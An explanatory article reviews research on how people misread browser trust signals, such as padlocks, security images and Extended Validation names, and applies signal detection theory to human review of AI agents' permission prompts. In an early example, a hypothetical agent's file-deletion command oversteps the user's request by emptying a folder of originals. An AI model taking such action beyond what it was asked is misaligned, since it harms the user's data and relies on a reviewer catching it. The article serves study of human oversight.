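# Why people misread trust signals, and what this means for letting AI agents act

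## What is a trust signal, and how can we tell whether people read it well?

A trust signal is anything an interface shows to help a person decide whether to rely on a website, a program or an action. Web browsers have shown such signals for decades, such as padlocks and company names beside the web address and warnings in front of suspicious pages. AI systems that send messages and spend money for their users now come with similar signals. Measuring whether people read these signals well is harder than it looks.

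The best-known example is the small padlock that browsers long displayed beside the address when a connection was encrypted. It is a passive indicator, meaning that it doesn't interrupt the user. An active warning stops the user until they choose what to do. When a browser flags a page as a possible fake bank login, it can block the page until the user leaves or clicks a link to continue. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* treats the difference as one of degree, on a scale from an icon that only changes colour to a message the user must deal with before continuing the task.

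An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a person's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the duplicate photographs on a laptop. The agent compares the files and writes a command to delete some of them. Before the command runs, the user sees its text, with buttons to allow or deny it. This request to allow or deny a single action before the agent takes it is called a permission prompt. The user should allow the command if it deletes only the duplicates. If it would also empty a folder of originals, the agent is going beyond what the user asked for, which is called overreach, and the user should deny it.

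A phishing warning appears because software has already found something wrong, and it recommends leaving the site, whereas a permission prompt can appear simply because deleting files is the kind of action that needs approval, and it recommends nothing. Cranor distinguishes warnings, which alert people to a hazard so that they act at once, from notices, which give people information so that they can judge for themselves. A permission prompt interrupts the user like a warning but leaves the decision to them like a notice. Researchers studying a warning can at least measure adherence, the number of people who did what it recommended. Because a permission prompt makes no recommendation, researchers have to know which actions were in fact dangerous to tell whether people responded well.

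### From the signal to the decision

Safety researchers studied labels and signs on physical products long before anyone supervised an AI agent. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews that work and sets out a model of how a warning takes effect. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to pay attention to it and understand it. The receiver's beliefs and motivation then affect whether they act on it. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter) describes a later version of the model, which splits attention into switching to the warning and staying with it long enough to take it in. A block at any stage can end the process.

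Cranor adapted this model to computer security and added two factors that matter less for product labels. The first is capability, since people sometimes understand an instruction but cannot carry it out. The second is interference, such as an attacker faking a signal. Researchers have shown that a malicious web server could make browsers display the lock icon without a secure connection.

For most purposes, we can reduce the chain to four steps: noticing the signal, understanding it, believing it, and acting on it. The photograph prompt can fail at each step.

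People have to notice a signal before they can read it, and placement strongly affects whether they do. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were working with. A permission prompt is easy to notice because the agent waits for an answer. But a user can see the prompt and click without reading the command. Frequent prompts make this more likely through habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly.

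The next step is comprehension, which means understanding what a signal tells you and what it does not promise. For physical warnings, the international standard that Wogalter and colleagues cite requires at least 67% of the general population to understand a warning, and the American standard requires 85%. To understand the photograph prompt, a user has to know which folders the command affects and whether the deletion is permanent. Cranor separates understanding a message from knowing what to do about it. A user might well understand that a command is risky without knowing how to find out more.

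People can understand a warning and still not believe it. In a study of phishing warnings that Cranor uses as a worked example, one participant took the browser's option to continue to the site as evidence of safety, saying "I figured it couldn't be that bad". False alarms can also make people take later warnings less seriously.

The last step is action. Refusing the command is harder here because it delays removing the duplicates, which is what the user wanted. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield and colleagues, 2016) found that people performed differently when they evaluated messages than when they decided how to respond to them. A quiz about which commands look dangerous may therefore poorly predict what the same people do when a prompt is holding up their work.

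Cranor offers her framework as a checklist for finding failures, not as a precise model of the mind. People may skip or repeat steps, and they may also reach the right outcome through a misunderstanding. Some participants in the phishing study believed the fraudulent email was genuine and thought the warning meant a temporary fault at the website. They kept clicking the link, but the browser blocked them every time, so they stayed safe. If we judged by outcome alone, we would count the warning as a success for these people, even though they had not understood it.

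### Trust that fits the system

People can misread a trust signal by trusting too much or too little, so we can't judge how well they read it by how much they trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, treats both cases as the same kind of failure.

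They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be an autopilot or a human colleague. Reliance is a behaviour that usually accompanies trust, but an operator may trust an automatic system and still not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to misuse it, while distrust falls short of them and leads people to leave a useful system unused.

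Trust can meet this definition on average and still be wrong in a particular case. An agent whose actions are safe 98 times in 100 deserves a good deal of trust on average, but that doesn't help a user who is looking at one of the two unsafe actions. Lee and See therefore add two properties to the definition. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how far it follows a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. All three properties matter for permission prompts, so calibrated trust here means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong.

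So if users report more trust after a redesign, that does not show the redesign helped them, because their trust may have moved towards the system's real quality or away from it. Lee and See collect a good deal of evidence that trust responds to surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, how credible people found a website depended heavily on features such as a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

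### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

A reviewer of permission prompts can make a mistake by approving a dangerous action or by refusing a safe one, so we need two numbers to describe their performance. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of safe actions they refuse.

Neither number measures judgement alone, because a person who refuses more of everything will catch more danger and also block more harmless work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates how well people distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones and how readily they refuse. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. In this account, applied to permission prompts, each prompt arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Dangerous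 prompts arouse more on average, but suspicion varies within both kinds, so the two distributions overlap. The reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

Discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Caution is the general tendency to refuse, whatever the case. Its measure, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

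c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.03) is about −1.88. The formulas follow from placing the average suspicion at 0 for safe prompts and d′ for dangerous ones, and the threshold at t. Then z(false refusal rate) equals −t and z(catch rate) equals d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d′. Adding them and multiplying by −½ leaves t − d′/2, the threshold's distance from the midpoint. A negative c means a lean towards refusing and a positive c means a lean towards approving, so more caution means a *lower* c.

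Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the theory with a d′ of 2 and a threshold half a standard deviation above the lower average. A reviewer like that would catch 93% of dangerous actions and refuse 31% of safe ones. If the threshold rose to 2 standard deviations above that average, the same reviewer would catch 50% and refuse about 2%, with no change in their ability to tell the cases apart.

This distinction matters when choosing how to correct errors. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because inspectors become less ready to call an item faulty, not because they get worse at seeing faults, so training them to see faults better would usually not address the cause.

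In an invented example, an agent produces 200 permission prompts, 4 dangerous and 196 safe. A careful reviewer refuses all 4 dangerous prompts and 2 safe ones. A careless reviewer refuses 6 prompts at random, so on average catches 6 × 4/200 = 0.12 dangerous prompts. A third reviewer, who is nervous but no better informed than the careless one, refuses half of the prompts at random.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 4) | Safe prompts refused (of 196) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
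|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 2 | 97% | 100% | 1% | 3.47 | 0.58 |
| Careless | 0.12 | 5.88 | 97% | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.88 |
| Nervous | 2 | 98 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The careful and the careless reviewer both approve 97% of prompts, but the careful one stops all four dangerous actions, while the careless one has about an 88% chance of stopping none of them. We therefore can't judge a reviewer from the approval rate alone, and a high approval rate for a real agent's prompts could come from either kind of reviewer. The careless reviewer even looks well calibrated on average, approving 97% of actions when 98% are safe.

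Overall accuracy is hardly better as a measure, because when danger is rare, the score depends mostly on the safe cases. The careful reviewer decides 198 of the 200 prompts correctly, or 99%. Someone who clicks "allow" every time without reading gets 196 right, or 98%, while letting through all four dangerous prompts.

The careful reviewer caught all four dangerous cases, but a catch rate of 100% gives an infinite z, so the table uses a common correction that counts 4 out of 4 as 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. With only four dangerous cases, a single miss would lower d′ from 3.47 to about 3.0. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for safe and dangerous prompts. We can't test this assumption from allow-or-deny answers alone, and if it is false, d′ also depends on how cautious the reviewer is.

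The nervous reviewer shows why more refusals are no better than more trust as evidence that people read a signal well. This reviewer catches nearly seventeen times as many dangerous actions as the careless reviewer, but cannot tell dangerous actions from safe ones. A company that measured only the catch rate before and after a training course could mistake more frequent refusals for better judgment.

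An experiment on phishing education found something very similar. Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people questions from existing phishing tests and varied the share of pages that were fraudulent from 25% to 100%. The number of pages people flagged had no detectable relation to the number that were fraudulent. The researchers then showed everyone standard anti-phishing material and tested them again with new questions. People flagged a substantially larger share of pages, but the number they flagged was still unrelated to the number that were fraudulent. Forty people is a small sample, and failing to find a correlation is weaker evidence than measuring a d′ of zero. Still, a study that counted only the fraudulent pages people caught could have reported that the education worked.

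A fair test has to include safe and dangerous cases and score the answers to both. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a study of who falls for fraudulent email, participants rated 40 emails, some safe and some phishing, on a four-point scale from definitely safe to definitely suspicious. The researchers used the ratings to compute d′, a measure of how well participants told the two kinds of email apart.

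Caution can still be worthwhile. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) compared ways of reducing phishing risk and found a greater net benefit in changing people's response bias, their general readiness to call a message phishing, than in improving their ability to detect it. Such a result is possible because one kind of error can do much more harm than the other. In the 200-prompt example, refusing everything prevents 4 dangerous actions and blocks 196 safe ones, so it is better than approving everything if one dangerous action does more than 49 times as much harm as one needless refusal. A deleted archive or an emptied bank account could plausibly be that harmful. But a user who refuses everything gets no work out of the agent, and the careful reviewer stops the same four dangerous actions while refusing only two safe ones.

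## What do people think the padlock means, and do they notice when it is missing?

A padlock in the address bar means that the browser has an encrypted connection to the domain named there, but it doesn't show whether the site's owner is honest. Mozilla's Firefox help page *How do I tell if my connection to a website is secure?* lists two guarantees: the browser has reached the site whose address appears in the bar, and encryption keeps eavesdroppers out.

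The padlock indicates that a site uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Before showing a padlock, the browser checks the site's certificate, in which an organisation called a certification authority confirms that the site's operator controls the domain name. A criminal who registers an address one letter away from a bank's controls that address, and so can get a valid certificate for it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) points out that certificates for public sites are free and easy to get. A customer who types a password into the fake bank page sends it to the criminal over an encrypted connection.

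Browsers have shown the padlock since the 1990s, when few sites used HTTPS. In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023), Google's Chrome security team explained why it was giving up the padlock. The team reported that even in 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. By 2023, Chrome on Windows loaded more than 95% of pages over HTTPS, and nearly all phishing sites used it too. The padlock therefore can't help people tell phishing sites from honest ones, and if they take it as a sign of honesty, it can only make them less cautious.

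A missing padlock indicates a different danger. Without HTTPS, an attacker between the user and the site can read the traffic or substitute a false page. People can therefore misread the padlock by trusting it too much or by not noticing when it is missing.

### What people expect from a padlock

Three Google employees, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), ran the largest study of the first mistake, *It builds trust with the customers*. They surveyed 1,880 US adults who had used Chrome in the past week. Each respondent saw a still picture of an unfamiliar online shop in a Chrome window. The researchers randomly assigned each picture to show a padlock beside the address, a neutral "tune" icon that looks like two sliders, or no icon. Each version came in a phone and a desktop layout, making six conditions.

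At the end of the survey, everyone saw the padlock and ticked as many meanings as they liked from a list. 70% ticked the correct answer, that the connection to the website is secure. But 74% ticked "the website is secure", and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% ticked connection security alone. Another 59% ticked it along with other protections, and the remaining 30% ticked only other things, such as protection from phishing.

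The 11% figure is strict, because someone could tick the vague answer "The website is secure" while thinking only of the connection, and a list of tempting answers encourages people to tick several. The 51% who thought it was safe to enter data are harder to excuse, because phishing sites exploit that belief. People did no better without a list. *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* (Carroll, 2023) describes a British survey that asked 463 web users this question. In it, 63% said they knew or thought they knew the answer, and 7% gave the correct meaning. Others believed that the padlock marked a genuine website or one free of viruses.

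Among respondents who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which more participants clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

Before the question about meaning, respondents had said whether they would probably continue with an order from the shop, and explained in their own words how they had judged it. 74% would have continued when the padlock was there, 53% when the neutral icon replaced it and 50% when there was no icon. One of the researchers read all the explanations and marked those that mentioned the padlock or its absence. Splitting the answers this way shows where the drop came from:

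| Icon beside the address | Would continue, all respondents | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it | Would continue, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 63% |
| Neutral icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | 63% |
| No icon | 50% | 26% | 17% | 61% |

The 63% for the neutral icon can be calculated from the other figures in its row. The last column hardly changes from row to row, so nearly all of the effect came from the minority who mentioned the padlock. Most respondents talked about the shop's appearance or contents instead. One said, "It looks professional enough to have adequate security."

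All of these people were looking at a legitimate shop, so those put off by the missing padlock were refusing a safe one. The survey included no fraudulent shop, so it measures how the padlock changes caution but not whether people refuse fraudulent shops more often than safe ones (discrimination).

The same problem affects the survey's most encouraging result. The researchers showed everyone the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon in Chrome, which stated that the connection was secure. Among the people who had mentioned the missing padlock, the share who would continue rose to 78% in both conditions, from 21% with the neutral icon and 17% with no icon. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues conclude that designers who remove the padlock should make the panel easy to find. The panel corrected a needless fear here, but it could show the same statement for a phishing site with a valid certificate,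 and might reassure the same people just as much.

### What bank customers did when the signals disappeared

To find out whether people act on a missing padlock, researchers have to remove it while people are busy with something else. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues did this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007) with 67 customers of one bank, most of them university students. Each did online banking tasks on a laptop, alone in a classroom, for $25. To keep participants' finances private, the researchers asked only for details such as whether the number of pennies in the balance was odd or even.

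The first login was normal. At each of the next three, software on the laptop gave a stronger clue that the connection might be insecure:

1. The padlock and the letters "https" disappeared from the browser.
2. The customer's site-authentication image disappeared as well. This is a picture that the customer has chosen in advance, and the bank displays it above the password box to prove that the page is genuine. In its place was a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, with the word "maintenance" misspelled.
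3. A full-page warning replaced the password page. It came from Internet Explorer 7, a browser that Microsoft was about to release, and it advised the customer to close the site.

One group of 28 participants used their own bank accounts. A second group of 19 played the role of a doctor with a test account, and a third group of 20 played the same role but were also told that the doctor cared about keeping the password safe. The connection to the bank was secure throughout, although it didn't look secure.

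When the padlock disappeared, all 63 people whose actions the researchers could verify still logged in, including 27 who were using their own accounts. When asked whether they had any difficulty with the task, none of them mentioned the missing signs. The sample is too small to prove that no customer ever reacts. Even if one customer in ten would have stopped, there is about a 6% chance that a group of 27 would include none of them.

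The missing image stopped very few people. 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts entered their passwords without it, as did all 35 role players. The warning page stopped more people, but 30 of 57 still went past it, including 8 of the 22 on their own accounts. We can't use these numbers to rank the three signals, because everyone encountered them in the same order and the earlier clues may have made people more suspicious by the time they reached the later ones.

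The instruction about keeping the password safe had no detectable benefit. Comparing the groups also let Schechter and colleagues test the effect of role playing, which researchers often use because it would be unethical to put people's real money at risk. In this experiment, 63% of the role players ignored all three clues, compared with 36% of the people using their own accounts, and the difference in the number of clues ignored was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Pretend stakes may therefore make people look more careless than they are. They can't explain the padlock result, though, since the people using their own accounts ignored its absence as completely as everyone else.

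Critics of the experiment have argued that a classroom and a list of tasks push people to obey. Three recruits, possibly the most careful, refused to sign the consent form because of security concerns. But a customer at home with a bill to pay may have a stronger reason to log in than a student doing a researcher's task.

### A second test of security images

Lee and Bauer (2014), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, tried to remove some of these pressures. They built a fictitious bank website and recruited people online to test its "direct deposit functionality". Participants used their own computers and logged in five times over at least five days to report a deposit, and they kept the money. Each login page showed the security image and an instruction not to enter a password if they didn't recognise it. At the last login, the site replaced the image with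 an "under maintenance" picture for five minutes. Of the 482 people who finished the study, 352 (73%) entered their passwords anyway.

The researchers compared twelve versions of the study, and most of the changes made no clear difference. In the standard version, 75% of people logged in when the image was missing. When people had to click on the image at every earlier login, which made it hard to miss, 74% did. With an image nine times larger, 87% did, though the increase could be due to chance. Neither doubling people's pay nor telling them that internet banks had recently been attacked had a significant effect.

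Only a blinking image gave a statistically significant improvement, with 57% logging in when it was missing (p = 0.044). Lee and Bauer suggest that banks consider blinking images, but the evidence is weak. They made eleven comparisons with the standard version, and if those comparisons were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one significant result even if no change worked. Another version combined blinking with a picture that participants supplied and had to click, and 74% of that group logged in.

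Inattention can't fully explain these failures. Only 7.5% of the people in the standard version agreed afterwards that they hadn't looked at the image before entering their password. Many participants emailed the researchers to ask whether they should log in without it. Others may well have noticed the change and accepted the excuse, since websites do go down for maintenance. In terms of the four steps from the previous section, these people would have noticed the signal but not believed that anything was wrong. An attacker can choose the excuse, so a missing image is a weak warning even for people who look for it. Some people may also have noticed and not cared, because the bank was fictitious. One participant wrote that they would never have logged in to a real account that way.

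A third study, which Lee and Bauer discuss, seems to disagree with both of these. Herzberg and Margulies ran simulated attacks on the website where computer science students submitted their coursework, and about 60% of the students detected a fake page by its missing image. Herzberg and Margulies credited their design, which made students click on the image at each login. But when Lee and Bauer tested a version that required a click, it did no better than their standard one. The students in the coursework study also knew that attacks were coming and could earn bonus marks for spotting them, and the analysis left out the 26% who didn't try. The students probably noticed more because looking for attacks was part of their task.

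### Why people say they would stop and then carry on

In the 2022 survey, about four in five of the people who mentioned a missing padlock said they wouldn't go on with the order, but in the bank experiment nobody stopped. The results conflict less when we count everyone in the survey who was shown no padlock, because only about a quarter of them mentioned its absence, and half of the whole group would have continued. But the results still conflict, because if a quarter of bank customers had been ready to stop, the chance of finding none of them in a group of 27 would be less than one in a thousand.

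The biggest difference is probably that the survey showed people a picture of a website and asked them to judge its trustworthiness, so their task was to look for signs of security. The bank customers were trying to look up the time of their last login. To notice a missing padlock, they had to remember that there should be one and look for it at the right moment. This is hard even for people who are paying attention. In the survey, 44% of respondents mentioned the padlock when it was there, but only 26% mentioned its absence when there was no icon. An agent that put a badge on every action it had checked would have the same weakness, because its users would need to notice when an action had no badge.

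The two situations also differed in what people lost by stopping. People who turned down an imaginary order lost nothing, while those who refused to log in left the job undone. The survey used a shop that nobody knew, whereas the bank's customers already trusted their bank and were looking at a page that otherwise seemed right. The studies are also fifteen years apart, and in 2007 the padlock sat in the bottom corner of the browser window. Schechter and colleagues warn that the bank's own instructions may have led customers to watch for the image instead.

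No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people rarely think about the padlock in ordinary browsing, or consciously decide whether to trust a site. Their survey is good evidence of what people believe about the padlock when asked, but poor evidence of how many would act on that belief while busy.

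### What replaced the padlock

In September 2023 Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with the tune icon. The Chrome team gave three reasons on the Chromium Blog: the new icon doesn't imply that a site is trustworthy, it is more obviously clickable, and people already associate it with settings. The padlock moved into the panel that the icon opens, next to the connection details. On iPhones, where users couldn't tap the padlock, the team planned to remove it entirely. Chrome still marked sites without HTTPS as "Not secure", so users didn't have to notice a missing padlock to learn that a connection was unencrypted.

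Some people objected to losing the familiar padlock. TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning* called the new icon confusing and the padlock one of the browser's most important safety features. It also said that the padlock showed whether a website was secure, which is the overly generous reading that 74% of the survey respondents chose.

The survey's own results are a better objection. Without a padlock, fewer people were willing to buy from an honest shop, and those who wanted more information had more trouble finding the neutral icon. When asked where they would click to learn about the site's security, 50% chose the padlock and 40% chose the tune icon. But when the Chrome team tried a neutral icon, real users opened the panel more often and didn't express confusion. The results may differ because the survey asked people to look for security information, while real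 users also open the panel for other reasons, such as changing a site's permissions. The team's post gives no numbers from this trial.

On balance, the case for the change is stronger, since the padlock encouraged a false belief and phishing sites could display it for free. But there is little reason to expect that the change alone made people better at recognising phishing, because it removed a misleading reassurance without adding anything that helps people tell honest sites from dishonest ones. Google's *Check if a site's connection is secure* still advises people to check the site's name even when the connection is secure.

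Apple went further in 2025 and removed the padlock from Safari's address bar for HTTPS sites without replacing it with another icon. WebKit's developers, who build Safari's browser engine, wrote that the padlock could create "a false sense of trustworthiness". Users can still find connection details in a menu. Microsoft has kept the padlock in its Edge browser and, on a support page, tells people to look for it.

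In March 2026, Firefox 149 combined the browser's privacy and security panels into one, marked by a single shield, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). A check mark on the shield means that the connection is encrypted and that Firefox is blocking trackers on the site. This may be a step backwards, because a shield with a check mark looks at least as much like general approval as a padlock does, and it combines two separate facts, neither of which is about the site owner's honesty. A phishing site with a valid certificate could get the check mark as easily as it got the padlock.

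So the four browsers now mark the same encrypted connection in four different ways. In 2023, Carroll argued that such inconsistency confuses people and called on browser companies to agree on a single design. The browsers are more consistent about unencrypted connections, which Chrome, Edge and Firefox all mark as a problem. Google plans to go further in Chrome 154, scheduled for October 2026, which would by default ask users for permission before first opening a public site without HTTPS. In a trial, Thompson and colleagues found that the median user would see this question less than once a week.

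## Why did verified company names in the address bar not help?

Fraudulent sites could get a padlock as easily as honest ones, so certification authorities began selling a more expensive kind of certificate, called Extended Validation (EV). The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019) dates EV certificates to 2007. To get one, an organisation had to prove that it legally existed. Browsers then displayed its name beside the web address, often in green. By the end of 2019, Safari, Chrome and Firefox had all removed the name from the address bar.

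### How the name was meant to work

An ordinary certificate is called domain-validated, because the authority checks only who controls the domain. An EV certificate took more steps:

1. A company applies to a certification authority and pays a premium.
2. The authority looks the company up in an official register to confirm that it exists. It also calls a telephone number that an independent business directory lists for the company.
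3. The authority confirms that the company controls the domain, and issues a certificate containing its legal name and the place where it registered.
4. The browser displays the name and a country code in the address bar, which a web page cannot alter.
5. A user who lands on a copy of the company's site notices that the name is missing and leaves.

Under the industry's guidelines, the main purpose of EV was to tell users which legal entity runs a site, and protection from phishing was secondary. According to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), EV was never meant to show that a company is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe.

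The fifth step depends on people noticing a missing signal, which bank customers had failed to do with the padlock. Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019) called this dependence one of the biggest downsides of the display. Even someone who noticed could not conclude much without remembering which sites should show a company name, because most honest sites showed none. Stebila's *Reinforcing bad behaviour* (2010) found that only 16 of 125 popular sites with a login used an EV certificate. Six of those 16 served the login page without encryption, so their customers saw no company name when they typed a password.

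Users also had to recognise the company name. The legal name often differed from the brand. For example, the budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.", and one site in Stebila's sample belonged to a company called "Various Inc."

### Fake windows and the effect of training

A web page can't alter the address bar, but it can contain a picture of one. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, tested this trick on 27 people as EV certificates were being introduced. Participants first explored the real websites of PayPal and Bank of the West in Internet Explorer 7, which turned the whole address bar green for EV sites. They then opened 12 links and judged whether each led to a real site or a fraudulent copy. Some copies had lookalike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Others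 displayed a fake browser window inside the page, with an address bar and a padlock that opened false certificate details.

One group never saw a green bar, a second saw it without explanation, and a third saw it after reading part of the browser's help file. The green bar made no detectable difference to the second group, and nobody in that group mentioned using its colour. Across all three groups, the fake windows fooled people 63% of the time, and lookalike addresses fooled them 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning. Only three people spotted every fake window. Two had tried browser features that didn't work in the fake windows, and the third distrusted all pop-up windows.

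With about nine people in each group, the researchers could have detected only a very large benefit from the green bar. But they had told everyone to look for fraud, which should have helped.

The help file made people more trusting. Its readers were more likely to accept a genuine PayPal page that looked odd, but they were also more likely than the group without green bars to accept the fake windows (p = 0.042). The file described the browser's phishing warnings as well as EV, and several readers expected a warning on every phishing page. When none appeared, they assumed the page was safe and ignored the missing green bar. Anti-phishing material had the opposite effect in Anandpara's experiment and made people flag more pages. Jackson's sample is too small to show how large the help file's effect was, but the file seems to have changed how cautious people were, not how well they told real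 pages from fake ones.

A more visible design might have helped people notice the name. Van Oorschot, Sobey and colleagues (2008) tracked people's eye movements and found that nobody noticed the EV display in Firefox, while more than half noticed the researchers' redesigned version. But only a few of the 28 participants seemed to use the new version when making decisions, according to Thompson and colleagues' review.

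### Hiding the name from millions of people

Thompson and colleagues all worked at Google, so they could test the company name on people outside a laboratory. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of the users of its standard release and continued to show it to another 1%. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. On a site with an EV certificate, people in the first group saw only a padlock, so the genuine site looked the same as a perfect copy with an ordinary certificate would have.

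If people relied on the name, some should have hesitated when it disappeared. The researchers measured whether people left the page, submitted forms, let Chrome fill in their credit card details or downloaded files, and how often they opened the site information panel behind the padlock.

| Behaviour on EV sites | Name shown | Name hidden | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
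|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Accepted the suggested card details | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Opened the information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

The card figures are shares of the times Chrome offered a suggestion, and the others are shares of page visits. Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. The range for form submissions is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny effect, in which hiding the name prevented fewer than one submission in a hundred. The result for downloads is less conclusive because its range includes a drop of more than a quarter.

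People who saw the name opened the information panel more than ten times as often, but they rarely did anything there. They opened the certificate's details on 0.0022% of page visits, compared with 0.0017% for people who didn't see the name, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the name may have made a bigger target for accidental clicks, or may have made people curious without affecting their decisions, but they cannot tell which from their data.

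A separate analysis of the 20 most visited EV sites gave the best evidence that the name mattered to anyone. At one site, people who didn't see the name loaded 14.3 pages on average, compared with 18.6 for those who did, and the difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for making 60 comparisons. Four other sites had drops that were not significant after the correction. The researchers couldn't adjust these counts for how much each person usually browsed, so the drops may reflect ordinary variation.

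Every site in the experiment was genuine, which is an important limit. Someone who opens their own bank from a bookmark has good reason to carry on without a company name, but may be more suspicious after following a link in a strange email. The addresses were also correct. On a fake PayPal page with an obviously wrong address, a missing name might prompt a user to read the address and catch the fraud, but Thompson and colleagues say they did not test this. They also could not see subtler reactions, such as typing a throwaway password. The experiment therefore shows that people hardly ever react to a missing name on a familiar site, but it doesn't directly measure how many people the name might have protected from phishing.

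### Genuine certificates for misleading names

Even a user who read the name every time could be misled, because the certification authority checked only that a company with that name existed. In *First part of phishing with EV*, Burton describes how he registered a British company called "Identity Verified" for less than £40. He added his mobile number to a business directory that certification authorities consult, then applied to Symantec for a free trial certificate, which arrived in little more than a day. He put copies of the Google and PayPal pages on a site called nothing.org.uk. Safari at that time displayed the company name in place of the address, so a visitor would have seen "Identity Verified" but not the real domain.

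Burton had used his real identity, though he argued that a criminal could buy a stolen one for a few pounds. Another large authority, Comodo, refused his application.

In 2017 Ian Carroll, who was still in high school, registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as a large payments business registered in Delaware. He could do this because each US state keeps its own company register. According to Willison (2017), he paid $100 for the company and $77 for an EV certificate. Carroll later said the whole thing took less than an hour of his time.

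The certificate authorities couldn't settle on a response. Comodo cancelled the certificate a few months later, but Comodo CA (2018) then apologised, saying Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. GoDaddy issued him a second certificate and cancelled it within hours. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, said in a Mozilla mailing list discussion started by Hardeman (2018) that this certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines.

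No obvious rule would have kept such certificates out. Burton's *Final part of phishing with EV* (2018) points out that a firm painting stripes on pavements could honestly call itself Stripe and would deserve a certificate too. It also quotes Gerv Markham's example of an online shop that gets an EV certificate, takes people's money for a week before Christmas and then vanishes, though the address bar named it accurately throughout.

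### Fourteen designs that made no difference

Chrome displayed a country code after the company name, so a careful user might have caught a duplicate company registered abroad. The code would not have distinguished the two companies named Stripe, because both were American. Thompson and colleagues tested the country code in a survey of 592 people in the US and 650 in Britain. The Americans saw a picture of PayPal's login page, and the British saw a picture of the login page of HSBC, a bank. The address bar showed the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil.

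People felt equally comfortable logging in whichever version they saw. In the American groups, between 56% and 68% felt very comfortable, with no significant difference between the versions (p = 0.88). Because the survey included both correct and incorrect codes, it comes closer than the field experiment to testing whether people can tell them apart, and it found no sign that they could. At most 8% of people in any group said the code looked strange. One wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

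A second survey compared two Safari designs, an older one that showed the company name and a newer one that showed the domain in green. Respondents' comfort again did not differ significantly between the designs. Among Americans who explained their answers, 13% of those shown the company name complained that they couldn't see the address, compared with 4% of those shown the domain.

The last seven designs were meant to make the address itself easier to read. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The end of that address, tinyurl.com, identifies the site's owner, and the designs used colour and layout to draw attention to it. When asked to identify the website, 85% of participants said it was Google. Even a design that displayed only "tinyurl.com" did not make people significantly less comfortable, although more of them mentioned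 vague worries about safety.

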